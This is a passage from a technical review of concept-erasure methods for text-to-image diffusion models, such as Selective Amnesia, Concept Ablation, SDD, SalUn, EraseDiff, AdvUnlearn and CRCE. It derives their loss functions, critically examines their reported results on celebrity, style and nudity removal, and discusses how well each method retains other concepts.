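Selective Amnesia lets the user choose what replaces the erased concept, which ESD leaves unspecified. For example, the prompt "Brad Pitt" might produce an ordinary middle-aged man. The objective also has two terms for retaining other concepts, the weight penalty and the training on generated images. Heng and Soh, who presented the method at NeurIPS 2023, took both from continual learning, the study of how to teach a neural network new tasks without losing the old ones.

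### Continual learning in reverse

A network that learns task A and then task B usually loses much of its skill at A, because training on B overwrites weights that A depends on. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) proposed pulling each weight toward its old value during training on B, more strongly for the weights that matter most to A. On a series of handwritten-digit tasks, a network trained without this pull forgot the earlier tasks. Pulling equally on every weight protected the earlier tasks better but left the network too little freedom to learn new ones. When the pull varied with each weight's importance, the network retained the earlier tasks and learned the new ones.

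Their derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights $\theta$ given the data. Heng and Soh apply the same reasoning to a model that has already learned everything. They divide its training data into $D_f$, the part to forget, and $D_r$, the part to remember. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta|D_f,D_r) \propto p(D_f|\theta)\;p(\theta|D_r)$$

where the omitted factor doesn't depend on the weights. Forgetting means finding weights that are probable given $D_r$ alone, as in a retain-only model, which has never seen the target. Rearranging gives

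$$p(\theta|D_r) \propto \frac{p(\theta|D_f,D_r)}{p(D_f|\theta)}$$

The denominator favours weights that make the target images improbable. The numerator favours weights that fit all the original data. The numerator is far too complicated to compute for a large network, so Heng and Soh use Kirkpatrick and colleagues' approximation, a bell curve centred on the trained weights $\theta^*$. Its logarithm is a simple sum:

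$$\log p(\theta|D_f,D_r) \approx -\lambda\sum_i \frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2 + C$$

The sum is the Fisher penalty, and $C$ contains the terms that don't depend on the weights. $F_i$ comes from the Fisher information matrix and measures how sensitive the model's fit is to weight $i$. To compute it, Heng and Soh take sample images, find the slope of each image's log-probability with respect to that weight, square the slopes and average them. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 50$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 25 to the penalty if $F_i$ is 100, but only 0.25 if $F_i$ is 1.

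### Adding replay

In preliminary experiments with the penalty alone, the model's ability to generate the data it should remember still declined over time. Heng and Soh therefore added generative replay, which *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (2017) introduced. In replay, a generative model produces examples of the old data to mix with the new data during training, so the originals don't have to be stored. *Memory Replay GANs* (2018) had already used replay to prevent forgetting in an image generator and compared it with the Fisher penalty as a baseline.

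To include replay in the derivation, Heng and Soh take the logarithm of the formula for $p(\theta|D_r)$ and add $\log p(D_r|\theta)$ to both sides. By Bayes' rule, the left side becomes twice $\log p(\theta|D_r)$, minus the log of the prior probability of the weights, which they treat as constant. Dividing by two gives

$$\log p(\theta|D_r) = \frac{1}{2}\left[-\log p(D_f|\theta) - \lambda\sum_i \frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2 + \log p(D_r|\theta)\right] + C$$

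Replay helps because the Fisher penalty is only a rough stand-in for the original data, and replay adds images of the things to remember. If every term were exact, adding replay would not change which weights are best. The original model generates the images, so the method doesn't require that model's training data.

### Why lowering the likelihood fails

The formula still requires making target images less probable, but a diffusion model doesn't provide the exact probability of an image. Training therefore uses a lower bound on the log-probability, called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). For a diffusion model, the ELBO is essentially the negative squared error in predicting the noise, apart from constants and the weighting of time steps.

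If training raises the lower bound on an image's log-probability to $-95$, the log-probability must be at least $-95$. But lowering the bound doesn't guarantee that the log-probability falls. It may stay at $-100$ while the bound drops from $-105$ to $-1{,}000$. The squared error also has no maximum, so training to increase it has no natural stopping point.

Heng and Soh tried the direct approach on a variational autoencoder (VAE), a simpler kind of generator that also trains on such a bound. They took a VAE that generated MNIST handwritten digits and trained it to lower the bound for the digit 0. It still generated zeros, and the other digits became much worse, even with replay.

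Selective Amnesia trains the model to make other images more probable for the target prompt $c_f$, instead of making the unwanted images less probable. The user chooses a surrogate distribution $q(x|c_f)$ of images that the prompt should produce instead, such as random static or pictures of something acceptable. The model then learns these images in the ordinary way, by raising the bound.

### The complete objective and its signs

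Heng and Soh maximise the log-likelihood of the surrogate images, minus the Fisher penalty, plus the log-likelihood of the replay images. They replace each log-likelihood with its ELBO. However, their paper defines the diffusion ELBO as a positive sum of squared noise errors. Maximising the objective as written would make the noise predictions worse, so the sum of squared errors needs a minus sign. Their formula for the VAE bound similarly adds a divergence term that it should subtract.

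Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, a later comparison of seven erasure methods, print a version with positive squared errors and a negative Fisher penalty. That version fails in either direction. Minimising it would reward large changes to important weights, and maximising it would reward bad noise predictions. As a loss to minimise, all three terms are positive:

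$$L_{\text{SA}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{surrogate}}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_f,t)\|^2\right]}_{\text{learn the replacement}} + \underbrace{\lambda\sum_i\frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2}_{\text{Fisher penalty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{replay}}\left[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_r,t)\|^2\right]}_{\text{remember the rest}}$$

Here $c_r$ is the prompt for each replay image. Kirkpatrick et al. and *Memory Replay GANs* likewise add the penalty to a loss they minimise.

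To erase "Brad Pitt" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Heng and Soh proceed as follows:

1. Have the language model GPT-3.5 write 5,000 random prompts, and generate an image for each with the original model.
2. Use these images to compute $F_i$ for the weights.
3. Generate 1,000 surrogate images with the prompt "a middle aged man".
4. Train on the surrogate images, now labelled "Brad Pitt", for 200 passes with $\lambda = 50$. At the same time, train on the 5,000 images from the first step as replay.

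Unlike ESD, Selective Amnesia uses the actual noise mixed into a chosen image as the noise target. If training succeeds perfectly, the model responds to "Brad Pitt" as it does to "a middle aged man", and stronger guidance strengthens the replacement.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Heng and Soh justify the surrogate with a theorem. Let $p(x|c_f)$ be the true distribution of target images, and suppose the original weights $\theta^*$ reproduce the full training distribution perfectly. Let $\theta^q$ be the weights that maximise the likelihood of the surrogate images for the target prompt. Then

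$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x|c_f)}\left[\log p(x|\theta^q,c_f)\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{p(x|c_f)}\left[\log p(x|\theta^*,c_f)\right]$$

So on average, target images are no more probable under the new weights than under the old. A corollary is that if $\theta^q$ reproduces the surrogate distribution perfectly, the drop equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, which measures how badly $q$ describes data drawn from $p$.

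Suppose a prompt can produce only two images, a portrait of Brad Pitt and a portrait of a stranger. The original model produces the Pitt portrait with probability 0.9, and the surrogate distribution produces it with probability 0.1. The average log-probability of the original model's images is $0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1 = -0.33$ under the original model and $0.9\ln 0.1 + 0.1\ln 0.9 = -2.08$ under the surrogate. The divergence is the difference between these averages, about 1.76. If the surrogate produced the Pitt portrait half the time, the divergence would be only 0.37.

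The theorem is weaker than it looks because its conclusion follows mostly from the assumption that $\theta^*$ is perfect. No distribution can give data a higher average log-probability than the distribution that generated the data, so under this assumption the inequality holds for any other weights, including weights that produce static for every prompt. The corollary is more useful because it relates the drop to the choice of surrogate.

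Neither result covers the full loss that Selective Amnesia minimises. The weights $\theta^q$ optimise only the surrogate term, while the full loss also includes replay and a penalty that pulls the weights back towards $\theta^*$. The theorem doesn't determine which weights minimise the full loss, or how close a finite training run gets to them.

Lower likelihood also doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone. A model that drew Brad Pitt only in black and white would give a lower average likelihood to the original pictures, which are mostly in colour, but he would still be recognisable. The inequality applies only to the target prompts, so it doesn't constrain what happens with prompts that describe the actor without naming him, with other concepts, or with the model's internal representation of him.

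### Digits and small photographs

The first experiments used small models and random noise as the surrogate. On MNIST, a classifier originally gave the generated zeros a 96.7% probability of being zeros. After Selective Amnesia, this fell to 5.8%. The entropy of the classifier's predictions was 2.19, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten classes, which means it was almost maximally uncertain about which digit each image showed.

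Heng and Soh then erased "airplane" from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured the quality of generated images in the other nine classes with FID, precision (how realistic the images are) and recall (how much of the real variety they cover). Higher is better for the last two. The last column gives the average probability that the classifier assigned to "airplane" for images generated from that label.

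| Model | FID | Precision | Recall | Airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.67 | 0.390 | 0.788 | 0.979 |
| Retain-only (nine classes) | 9.46 | 0.399 | 0.783 | – |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 19.3 | 0.286 | 0.770 | 0.700 |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 9.08 | 0.412 | 0.767 | 0.156 |
| $\lambda = 50$ | 8.41 | 0.428 | 0.760 | 0.142 |
| $\lambda = 100$ | 8.33 | 0.429 | 0.758 | 0.235 |
| $\lambda = 10$, no replay | 126 | 0.030 | 0.268 | 0.737 |

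Replay matters most, since without it FID rises from 9.08 to 126 and recall collapses. Weakening the Fisher penalty to $\lambda = 1$ doubles FID. At $\lambda = 10$, FID is slightly better than for both the original model and the retain-only model, but recall is a little lower, which Heng and Soh interpret as slight overfitting.

The airplane column is harder to explain. A weaker penalty should make forgetting easier, but at $\lambda = 1$ the classifier still assigns "airplane" an average probability of 0.70. Samples from the $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$ models look much alike. A classifier trained on photographs can give confident but meaningless labels to static, so this column may be a poor measure of how much of the concept remains.

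On STL10, a set of larger photographs, the probability of "airplane" fell from 0.987 to 0.019. FID worsened from 14.5 to 18.0, and recall fell from 0.796 to 0.713, compared with 0.803 for the retain-only model. Heng and Soh attribute the loss of variety to using only 5,000 replay images. Guidance may add to this loss, because it makes the replay images less varied than the model's training data. The scores pool all nine remaining classes, so they can't show whether "bird", a plausible neighbour of "airplane", degraded more than the others.

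### What the Fisher penalty protects

The Fisher penalty protects each weight in proportion to its squared slope averaged over the sample images, regardless of what the weight represents. A weight could be vital to one actress's face and irrelevant to everything else. If its squared slope is 1,000 on the one sample image that shows her and zero on the other 4,999, its average is 0.2. A weight with a squared slope of 1 on every image gets five times as much protection, even though losing it might not seriously harm any particular concept.

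The practical version of the penalty also treats each weight separately. The full Fisher matrix describes how pairs of weights jointly affect the fit, but it is too large to store for a big model, so Heng and Soh keep only its diagonal. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested this shortcut on an MNIST diffusion model small enough to compute the full matrix. The diagonal's relative error was close to 1.0 at every time step tested. Replacing the matrix with zeros would give an error of exactly 1.0, so the diagonal captured almost none of the full matrix.

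Wang and colleagues also trained diffusion models on successive groups of image classes. Their replay method trains the current model to match the previous model's noise predictions on generated images. Adding the diagonal penalty to this replay worsened average FID on all four datasets, for example from 10.1 to 14.3 on MNIST and from 61.2 to 72.6 on CIFAR10. But on ImageNet the penalty reduced average forgetting from 46.2 to 25.8 FID points, though with wide error margins.

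These results seem to conflict with the CIFAR10 ablation, where a stronger penalty clearly helped. The settings differ, though, because Wang and colleagues taught models new classes and used a different kind of replay. The penalty in Selective Amnesia may also work mainly by limiting how much the weights change overall, which would help even if it ranked their importance badly. Heng and Soh didn't compare it with an equal penalty on every weight, a test that would separate these explanations.

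General limits on weight changes also protect other concepts only partly. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025) added several such limits to two other erasure methods. They helped preserve concepts of a different kind from the target, such as objects after styles were erased. Concepts of the same kind were still damaged, especially those whose text was most similar to the target's.

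### Replacing Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie

For the main test on Stable Diffusion, Heng and Soh replaced Brad Pitt with "a middle aged man" and Angelina Jolie with "a middle aged woman". They had GPT-3.5 write 50 test prompts for each name and generated 20 images per prompt. They then used an open-source celebrity detector to find faces in the images and estimate the probability that each belonged to the erased person. The table gives the share of images with no detected face and the average probability for images with a detected face, which this report calls the likeness score.

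| Model | Pitt: no face | Pitt: likeness | Jolie: no face | Jolie: likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 0.606 | 11.7% | 0.738 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 14.1% | 0.005 | 11.9% | 0.033 |
| ESD-x | 34.7% | 0.020 | 32.6% | 0.034 |
| Selective Amnesia | 5.8% | 0.075 | 4.4% | 0.077 |

About a third of the ESD-x images had no detectable face. Heng and Soh's samples include ESD images unrelated to the prompt. Selective Amnesia nearly always produced a person, but the remaining likeness to Brad Pitt was almost four times as high as with ESD-x.

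Most faces scored close to zero and a few scored high (standard deviation 0.193), so the average of 0.075 doesn't mean that every face looked slightly like Pitt. Heng and Soh examined the five highest-scoring images and judged that, with one possible exception, nobody would mistake them for him. They suspect that Safe Latent Diffusion scored so well partly because its faces were often distorted. No independent raters checked either judgement.

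After Selective Amnesia, the model also produced fewer images without faces than the original model did. The surrogate probably explains this, since "a middle aged man" tends to produce portraits, while a prompt about Brad Pitt can produce other kinds of scene. If so, the training changed the composition of the images as well as the identity of the person in them. The choice of surrogate is flexible. In other demonstrations, Heng and Soh turned both actors into clowns and replaced Van Gogh's style with pop art.

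### Weaker results on nudity

For nudity, Heng and Soh used "a person wearing clothes" as the surrogate and trained on the target prompts "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". They trained only the layers outside cross-attention, as ESD-u does, for 500 passes. They counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected in images from the I2P prompts and in 1,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a naked person". The totals below sum their counts across body parts, and one image can contribute several detections.

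| Model | I2P prompts | Explicit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 809 | 3,845 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 555 | 2,785 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 204 | 1,363 |
| ESD-u | 133 | 254 |
| Selective Amnesia | 292 | 768 |

Selective Amnesia cut the total by 64% on I2P and by 80% on the explicit prompt. ESD-u did better on both, with reductions of 84% and 93%. The totals are rough because NudeNet gives false positives. Heng and Soh checked 16 of Selective Amnesia's I2P images that NudeNet had flagged for female genitalia, and six didn't show any.

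The difference between the two tests is consistent with how the loss works, since it trains the model to produce the surrogate images for four explicit words. Heng and Soh found that the I2P prompts that still produced nudity generally didn't use such words but named artistic styles or figures associated with it. They conclude that Selective Amnesia is better at removing specific concepts, such as a person, than broad ones that many different prompts can bring up. But ESD also trains on explicit wording, so the wording alone doesn't explain why it did better. Heng and Soh suggest that ESD benefits from a target designed around the way diffusion models combine predictions.

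### Concept leakage to similar celebrities

In an appendix, Heng and Soh tested whether erasing Angelina Jolie changed the model's images of other celebrities. They generated pictures of Jennifer Aniston, Oprah Winfrey and Jackie Chan on stage. Training all the layers slightly changed Aniston's appearance and had little effect on the other two. They call this effect "concept leakage" and suggest that the model associates Aniston more closely with Jolie because both are women of similar ethnicity.

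Heng and Soh view the effect as "a double-edged sword", since the same generalisation can extend an erasure to prompts that don't name the target. After Jolie was erased, for instance, images generated from a prompt for the film *Maleficent* no longer showed the character with her face. Training only the cross-attention layers left Aniston as recognisable as before, but also weakened the erasure on prompts that didn't name Jolie. Heng and Soh recommend training all layers to balance protecting other concepts with erasing the target from such prompts, and training only the cross-attention layers when protecting other concepts matters most.

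The evidence for leakage consists of sample images of three people, with no scores. Later work has measured the trade-off for other methods. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), for example, tested the erasure of "cat" and found that ESD preserved neighbouring concepts better than a method called SalUn but was less effective at removing cats.

### Why 5,000 replay images are too few

The replay term in the loss should protect Jennifer Aniston, but it can do so directly only if she appears in the replay images. If one random prompt in 10,000 mentions her, the probability that a set of 5,000 prompts never mentions her is $(1-1/10{,}000)^{5{,}000} \approx 0.61$. The celebrity detector in these experiments recognises 2,306 people. Even if every replay prompt named one of them, there would be only about two images per person, and none of dog breeds, painters or buildings.

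The Fisher penalty has the same limitation because Heng and Soh compute it from the same 5,000 images. Replay does not directly protect a concept missing from the set, and the penalty protects the weights that concept depends on only to the extent that they also matter to the images in the set.

This is a much smaller problem for CIFAR10, where 5,000 images provide roughly 500 per class. Good retention on a model with ten classes is therefore weak evidence of good retention on Stable Diffusion, which can respond to almost any phrase. More random images would help with common concepts but would still miss rare ones. Choosing the images deliberately is more efficient, and *SELECT* (2025) does this by adding concepts close to the target to the concepts to retain.

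### A later test on Stable Diffusion

Heng and Soh reported no retention scores for their Stable Diffusion models. Moon and colleagues later measured retention in version 1.5, using 33 targets that included celebrities, artists' styles, cartoon characters and unsafe content. For each target, they chose the 100 dictionary words closest to it according to CLIP and generated ten images per word. In the original model, 59.2% of these images showed what the word named. After Selective Amnesia, 13.1% did, the lowest percentage among the seven methods.

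The damage extended beyond close neighbours. After Selective Amnesia removed Taylor Swift, "Madonna" worked in one image out of ten, down from nine, and "rapper" in none, down from ten. Average FID on ordinary COCO captions rose from 13.2 to 26.5, while no other method exceeded 16.2. Moon and colleagues kept the original hyperparameters, so better tuning might reduce the harm, but these results suggest much more damage than the "slight changes" Heng and Soh described.

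However, Selective Amnesia removed celebrities better than it had in the 2023 test. The detector found the erased person in 0.2% of images after Selective Amnesia and 8.5% after ESD, whereas ESD had done better in the earlier test. Some of Selective Amnesia's success may come from the general damage, because an image without a recognisable face counts as a removal.

The benchmark also casts doubt on Selective Amnesia's main advantage, that it preserves the rest of the prompt. Moon and colleagues checked whether the other objects named in a prompt still appeared after an erasure. They appeared 50.8% of the time with Selective Amnesia, 54.8% with ESD and 56.4% with the original model. A surrogate can ensure that a person appears in place of Brad Pitt, but it doesn't ensure that the rest of the scene is preserved.

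### Computing cost

Erasing one celebrity took Heng and Soh about 20 hours on four RTX A6000 GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours. They report that tuning the settings gave similar results in 6 hours on two GPUs, or 12 GPU-hours. The Fisher calculation takes a lot of computation for a diffusion model because the bound for each image is a sum over all the time steps.

Moon and colleagues found that Selective Amnesia took more than 476 hours per model on a single A6000, including data preparation and the Fisher calculation, compared with 106 minutes for ESD.

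## Later methods that add anchor concepts and retention terms

ESD doesn't specify what should replace the target concept, and its loss has no term that protects other concepts. Selective Amnesia specifies a replacement and adds a protective term, but it is slow, and it protects other concepts with a random set of images. Most later methods that train on a model's outputs changed either the replacement or the protection.

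### Replacing the target with a broader concept

*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concept Ablation at about the same time as ESD. The user names an anchor concept, usually a broader category containing the target. The anchor for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet memes, is "cat", and the anchor for Van Gogh is paintings in general.

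To erase Grumpy Cat, ChatGPT writes 200 prompts about cats, and the original model generates 1,000 images from them. Each image then gets two prompts: the anchor prompt $c_a$ ("a cute little cat") and the target prompt $c_f$ ("a cute little Grumpy Cat"). Training adds noise to the image and minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[w_t\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_f,t) - \text{sg}\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_a,t)\big)\right\|^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_a,t)\right\|^2\right]$$

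where $w_t$ weights the time steps and "sg" means that training treats the enclosed prediction as fixed. (The paper prints these distances without the squares, but the divergence it derives the loss from gives squared ones.) The first term pulls the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" towards the prediction for "cat". The second is the ordinary diffusion loss on the anchor images. It is there because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", so changing the response to the longer phrase could also change the response to the shorter one.

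Kumari and colleagues also tried using the actual noise as the target in the first term, as Selective Amnesia does with its surrogate images. This version learned more slowly and was never clearly better, probably because the actual noise is a single random draw, while the anchor prediction is closer to an average over many draws and so gives a steadier signal. Their third attempt raised the loss on images of the target concept, which gradually turned the output into noise and damaged similar concepts.

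"Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models" compared training three sets of weights: the key and value matrices in cross-attention, the text embedding, and the whole U-Net. Training only the embedding preserved similar concepts slightly better than training cross-attention, but a small misspelling of the target's name could make the model generate the target again.

The choice of anchor mattered little in the one case Kumari and colleagues tested, where both "British Shorthair cat" and "Felidae", the cat family, worked as replacements for Grumpy Cat. But the retention term covers only the anchor, and they found that erasing Van Gogh's style sometimes degraded images in Monet's. Hong and colleagues also object that the method affects nearby concepts.

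### Replacing the target with an empty prompt

It is hard to choose an anchor for "nudity" or "violence". Safe self-Distillation Diffusion (SDD), which Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced, uses the empty prompt instead:

$$L_{\text{SDD}} = \left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_f,t) - \text{sg}\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big)\right\|^2$$

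SDD uses ESD's target with $\eta = 0$, except that the model being trained makes the prediction instead of a frozen copy. SDD trains only the cross-attention layers.

Kim and colleagues' method uses no retention data or retention term. To limit damage, it keeps a second copy of the model whose weights are a running average of the trained weights, $\bar\theta \leftarrow m\bar\theta + (1-m)\theta$. With $m = 0.999$, for example, each update moves the average a thousandth of the way towards the trained weights. The averaged copy generates the training samples and is also the finished model. When Kim and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style and prompted for his sunflowers, the directly trained copy produced photorealistic images, while the averaged copy still produced paintings of sunflowers, but not in his style.

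Averaging slows every change, wanted or unwanted. It also doesn't keep the empty-prompt prediction fixed, even though that prediction is both the training target and part of guided sampling for every other prompt. The penalty Hong and colleagues proposed for ESD would constrain that prediction.

Kim and colleagues tested nudity removal on 5,000 images from "[country] body" prompts. NudeNet flagged 74.2% of the original model's images, 14.3% after ESD-x with $\eta = 3$, and 1.7% after SDD. But SDD changed ordinary COCO images more than ESD-x did (LPIPS 0.180 against 0.159) and had a slightly worse FID (15.4 against 13.8). NudeNet flagged 43.3% of images after ESD-u, which therefore did worse than ESD-x, whereas Gandikota and colleagues found the reverse on I2P. ESD-x edits the layers that process the prompt, which may work better here because every prompt contains the word "body", while I2P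 prompts often produce nudity without mentioning it.

### Training on data to forget and data to keep

SalUn and EraseDiff start from two sets of labelled images, one to forget and one to keep. For the images to forget, both methods train the model to respond to the true label $c$ as it responds to a different label $c_m$:

$$L_f = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_m,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\right\|^2\right]$$

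For the images to keep, they use the ordinary diffusion loss, $L_r$.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, minimise a weighted sum of the two losses but update only some of the model's weights. They measure how steeply a forgetting loss changes with each weight of the original model, then freeze every weight whose slope is below a threshold. They did this because simpler methods failed on a CIFAR10 diffusion model. Training on airplane images with random labels damaged the model's images of other classes, and training only on the other classes left the model still able to generate airplanes.

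Selective Amnesia's Fisher penalty holds back weights that matter to a broad sample of images, while SalUn's mask frees the weights that matter to the target, even if other concepts depend on them. A weight that contributes to the wings of both airplanes and birds would have a steep slope and remain free to move, so only $L_r$ protects the model's ability to generate birds.

Wu, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models*, object to the weighted sum itself, because a step that lowers one loss can raise the other. Their method, EraseDiff, minimises $L_r$ subject to the constraint that $L_f$ is as low as further training could make it. Each round begins by training a temporary copy for a few steps on $L_f$ alone. The gap between the current model's $L_f$ and the copy's is called $g$. The update direction is then

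$$\delta = \nabla L_r + \lambda_t\nabla g,\qquad \lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\;\frac{a_t - \nabla g\cdot\nabla L_r}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\right\}$$

where $a_t$ sets the minimum progress on forgetting, and the weights move in the direction $-\delta$.

In a model with two weights, where $\nabla L_r = (1, 0)$, $\nabla g = (-0.6, 0.8)$ and $a_t = 0.1$, the dot product of the gradients is $-0.6$, so following $\nabla L_r$ alone would undo some of the forgetting. The formula gives $\lambda_t = 0.7$ and $\delta = (0.58, 0.56)$, a direction that lowers both losses. If $\nabla g$ were $(0.6, 0.8)$, the retention step would already make enough progress on forgetting, and $\lambda_t$ would be zero. When the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, no step can lower both losses, and the formula prioritizes forgetting.

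On the CIFAR10 "airplane" task, updates from the plain weighted sum alternated between helping one goal and the other, while EraseDiff's mostly helped both. Wu and colleagues report that EraseDiff ran 11 times as fast as Selective Amnesia and twice as fast as SalUn. They also prove that when training converges, neither loss can fall without the other rising. This is a weak guarantee of retention, since it can hold for a model that has forgotten a lot but generates everything else badly.

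### Lists of prompts to keep

A retention term can also use prompts instead of a labelled dataset. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced AdvUnlearn, which searches during training for adversarial prompts (wordings that still bring back the target) and erases those as well. This made the model much worse at ordinary images, so the method adds a penalty on a curated set of retain prompts $r$:

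$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,r,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,r,t)\right\|^2\right]$$

The penalty is zero when the edited model predicts the same noise as the original for every prompt in the set. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder instead of the U-Net. This made the erasure more robust, and other diffusion models can use the same edited encoder. But every prompt passes through the encoder, so the edit can affect all of them.

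CRCE, from Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, chooses its list separately for each target. A language model writes 15 synonyms to erase along with the target and 15 neighbouring concepts to keep. It also rates its confidence in each entry, which becomes a weight $k$ between 0.2 and 1. The loss adds two terms to ESD's:

$$L = L_{\text{ESD}} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s} k_s\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,s,t) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\right\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r} k_r\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,r,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,r,t)\right\|^2$$

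Each update randomly draws $M = 5$ synonyms $s$ and $N = 3$ neighbours $r$ from the lists. The synonyms use ESD's target for the erased concept, and the neighbours get the same penalty as AdvUnlearn's retain prompts.

"Synonym" is a loose term here. The entries for "horse" include "mare" and "racehorse", and those for Tom Cruise include "box-office megastar". Loose entries can also cause spillover. When Xue and colleagues erased the Joker, the list included "Gotham City antagonist", and the edited model could no longer draw Batman.

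The table compares these methods with ESD and Selective Amnesia.

| Method | Target | Replacement | Retention term | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | A short text | Prediction pointing away from the concept | None | Cross-attention (ESD-x) or the other layers (ESD-u) |
| Selective Amnesia | Prompts naming the concept | Images the user chooses | Fisher penalty and loss on replay images | All layers or a chosen part |
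| Concept Ablation | Prompts naming the concept | Prediction for a broader anchor | Diffusion loss on anchor images | Cross-attention, text embedding or whole U-Net |
| SDD | A short text | Prediction for an empty prompt | None, but averages the weights | Cross-attention |
| EraseDiff | Labelled images | Prediction for another label | Diffusion loss on images to keep, with a constrained update | No restriction |
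| SalUn | Labelled images | Prediction for another label | Diffusion loss on images to keep | Those with steep slopes on the target |
| AdvUnlearn | Adversarial prompts for the concept | As in ESD | Match to the original model on retain prompts | Text encoder |
| CRCE | A short text and its synonyms | As in ESD | Match to the original model on listed neighbours | Cross-attention keys and values |

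### What a retain list leaves unprotected

All the retention terms in the table apply to a limited set of prompts or images. They protect other concepts only to the extent that the training generalises, and they can also increase the damage to those concepts, as a small example shows. Suppose a model has two weights and outputs one number per concept. Van Gogh's number is the sum of both weights, Monet's depends only on the first and Gauguin's only on the second. Renoir's is 0.9 times the first plus 0.1 times the second. Erasure must lower Van Gogh's number by 1.

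Without a retain list, gradient descent lowers both weights by 0.5. Adding Monet to the list holds the first weight constant, so the second must fall by 1.

| Concept | Change with no list | Change with Monet listed |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh (target) | −1 | −1 |
| Monet | −0.5 | 0 |
| Renoir | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gauguin | −0.5 | −1 |

Listing Monet also protects Renoir, who isn't on the list but depends on nearly the same weights. However, it doubles the damage to Gauguin. A real network has far more weights, so an edit that spares all three painters may exist, but the loss doesn't favour it over one that harms Gauguin. In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) warn that training on a subset of concepts can introduce new biases and degrade other concepts unpredictably.

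For CRCE, Xue and colleagues trained on ten entries from each list and tested on the other five, which gives some evidence of how well the lists generalise. For "horse", the neighbours included "zebra" and "mule" in training and "donkey" and "giraffe" in testing. A vision-language model judged whether each image showed the concept in its prompt. The table gives the percentage of images that did, averaged over 20 erased objects. This percentage should be low for the target and its synonyms and high for the neighbours.

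| Model | Target | Listed synonyms | Unlisted synonyms | Listed neighbours | Unlisted neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 87.2 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| ESD-x | 3.3 | 37.7 | 39.9 | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| CRCE | 1.3 | 12.8 | 26.3 | 85.2 | 79.6 |
| CRCE, fixed list | 8.8 | 19.3 | 32.2 | 78.2 | 72.4 |
| CRCE, random nearby points | 26.7 | 58.1 | 62.4 | 86.6 | 84.8 |

CRCE kept 11 points more of the listed neighbours than ESD-x and 10 points more of the unlisted ones, so its protection generalised well. Its erasure generalised less well, improving on ESD-x by 25 points for listed synonyms and 14 for unlisted ones. The paper's text reports 12.8% as CRCE's result on synonyms, but 26.3% is the better guide to wordings that nobody listed. The retention test is also fairly easy, because the same language model chose the listed and unlisted neighbours in the same way. It gives little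 evidence about concepts that don't resemble either group.

Results for 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities were similar. CRCE kept 80% of the unlisted neighbours for characters and 87% for celebrities, compared with 71% and 68% for ESD-x. These categories are weak tests of synonym removal, because the original model produced the right character from only 30% of the unlisted synonyms and the right celebrity from 18%.

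The last two rows of the table show that results depend on how the list is chosen. Training on one fixed list instead of drawing new entries at each update lowered retention of unlisted neighbours from 79.6% to 72.4%. Sampling random points around the target in CLIP's text space protected neighbours best but left the target in 27% of images. Xue and colleagues write that full CRCE beats both variants on all metrics, but their figures contradict this. Distance in CLIP's text space is a poor guide to meaning. "Cat" is closer to "dog" (cosine similarity 0.91) than "service dog" is (0.86), so a rule that erases everything within a set distance of "dog" can't include "service dog" without also including "cat".

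Xue and colleagues also varied how many synonyms and neighbours each update uses, from one to ten of each. Between 48% and 56% of unlisted synonyms survived in the four settings with equal numbers of each, compared with 26% to 38% in the twelve settings with unequal numbers. They conclude that large numbers cause "semantic interference", citing the 54% that survived with ten of each, but 56% survived with one of each. Interference from large numbers therefore can't explain the pattern, which looks more like a quirk of the experiment. Among the unequal settings, retention of unlisted neighbours stayed between 79% and 82%, so the number per update hardly mattered.

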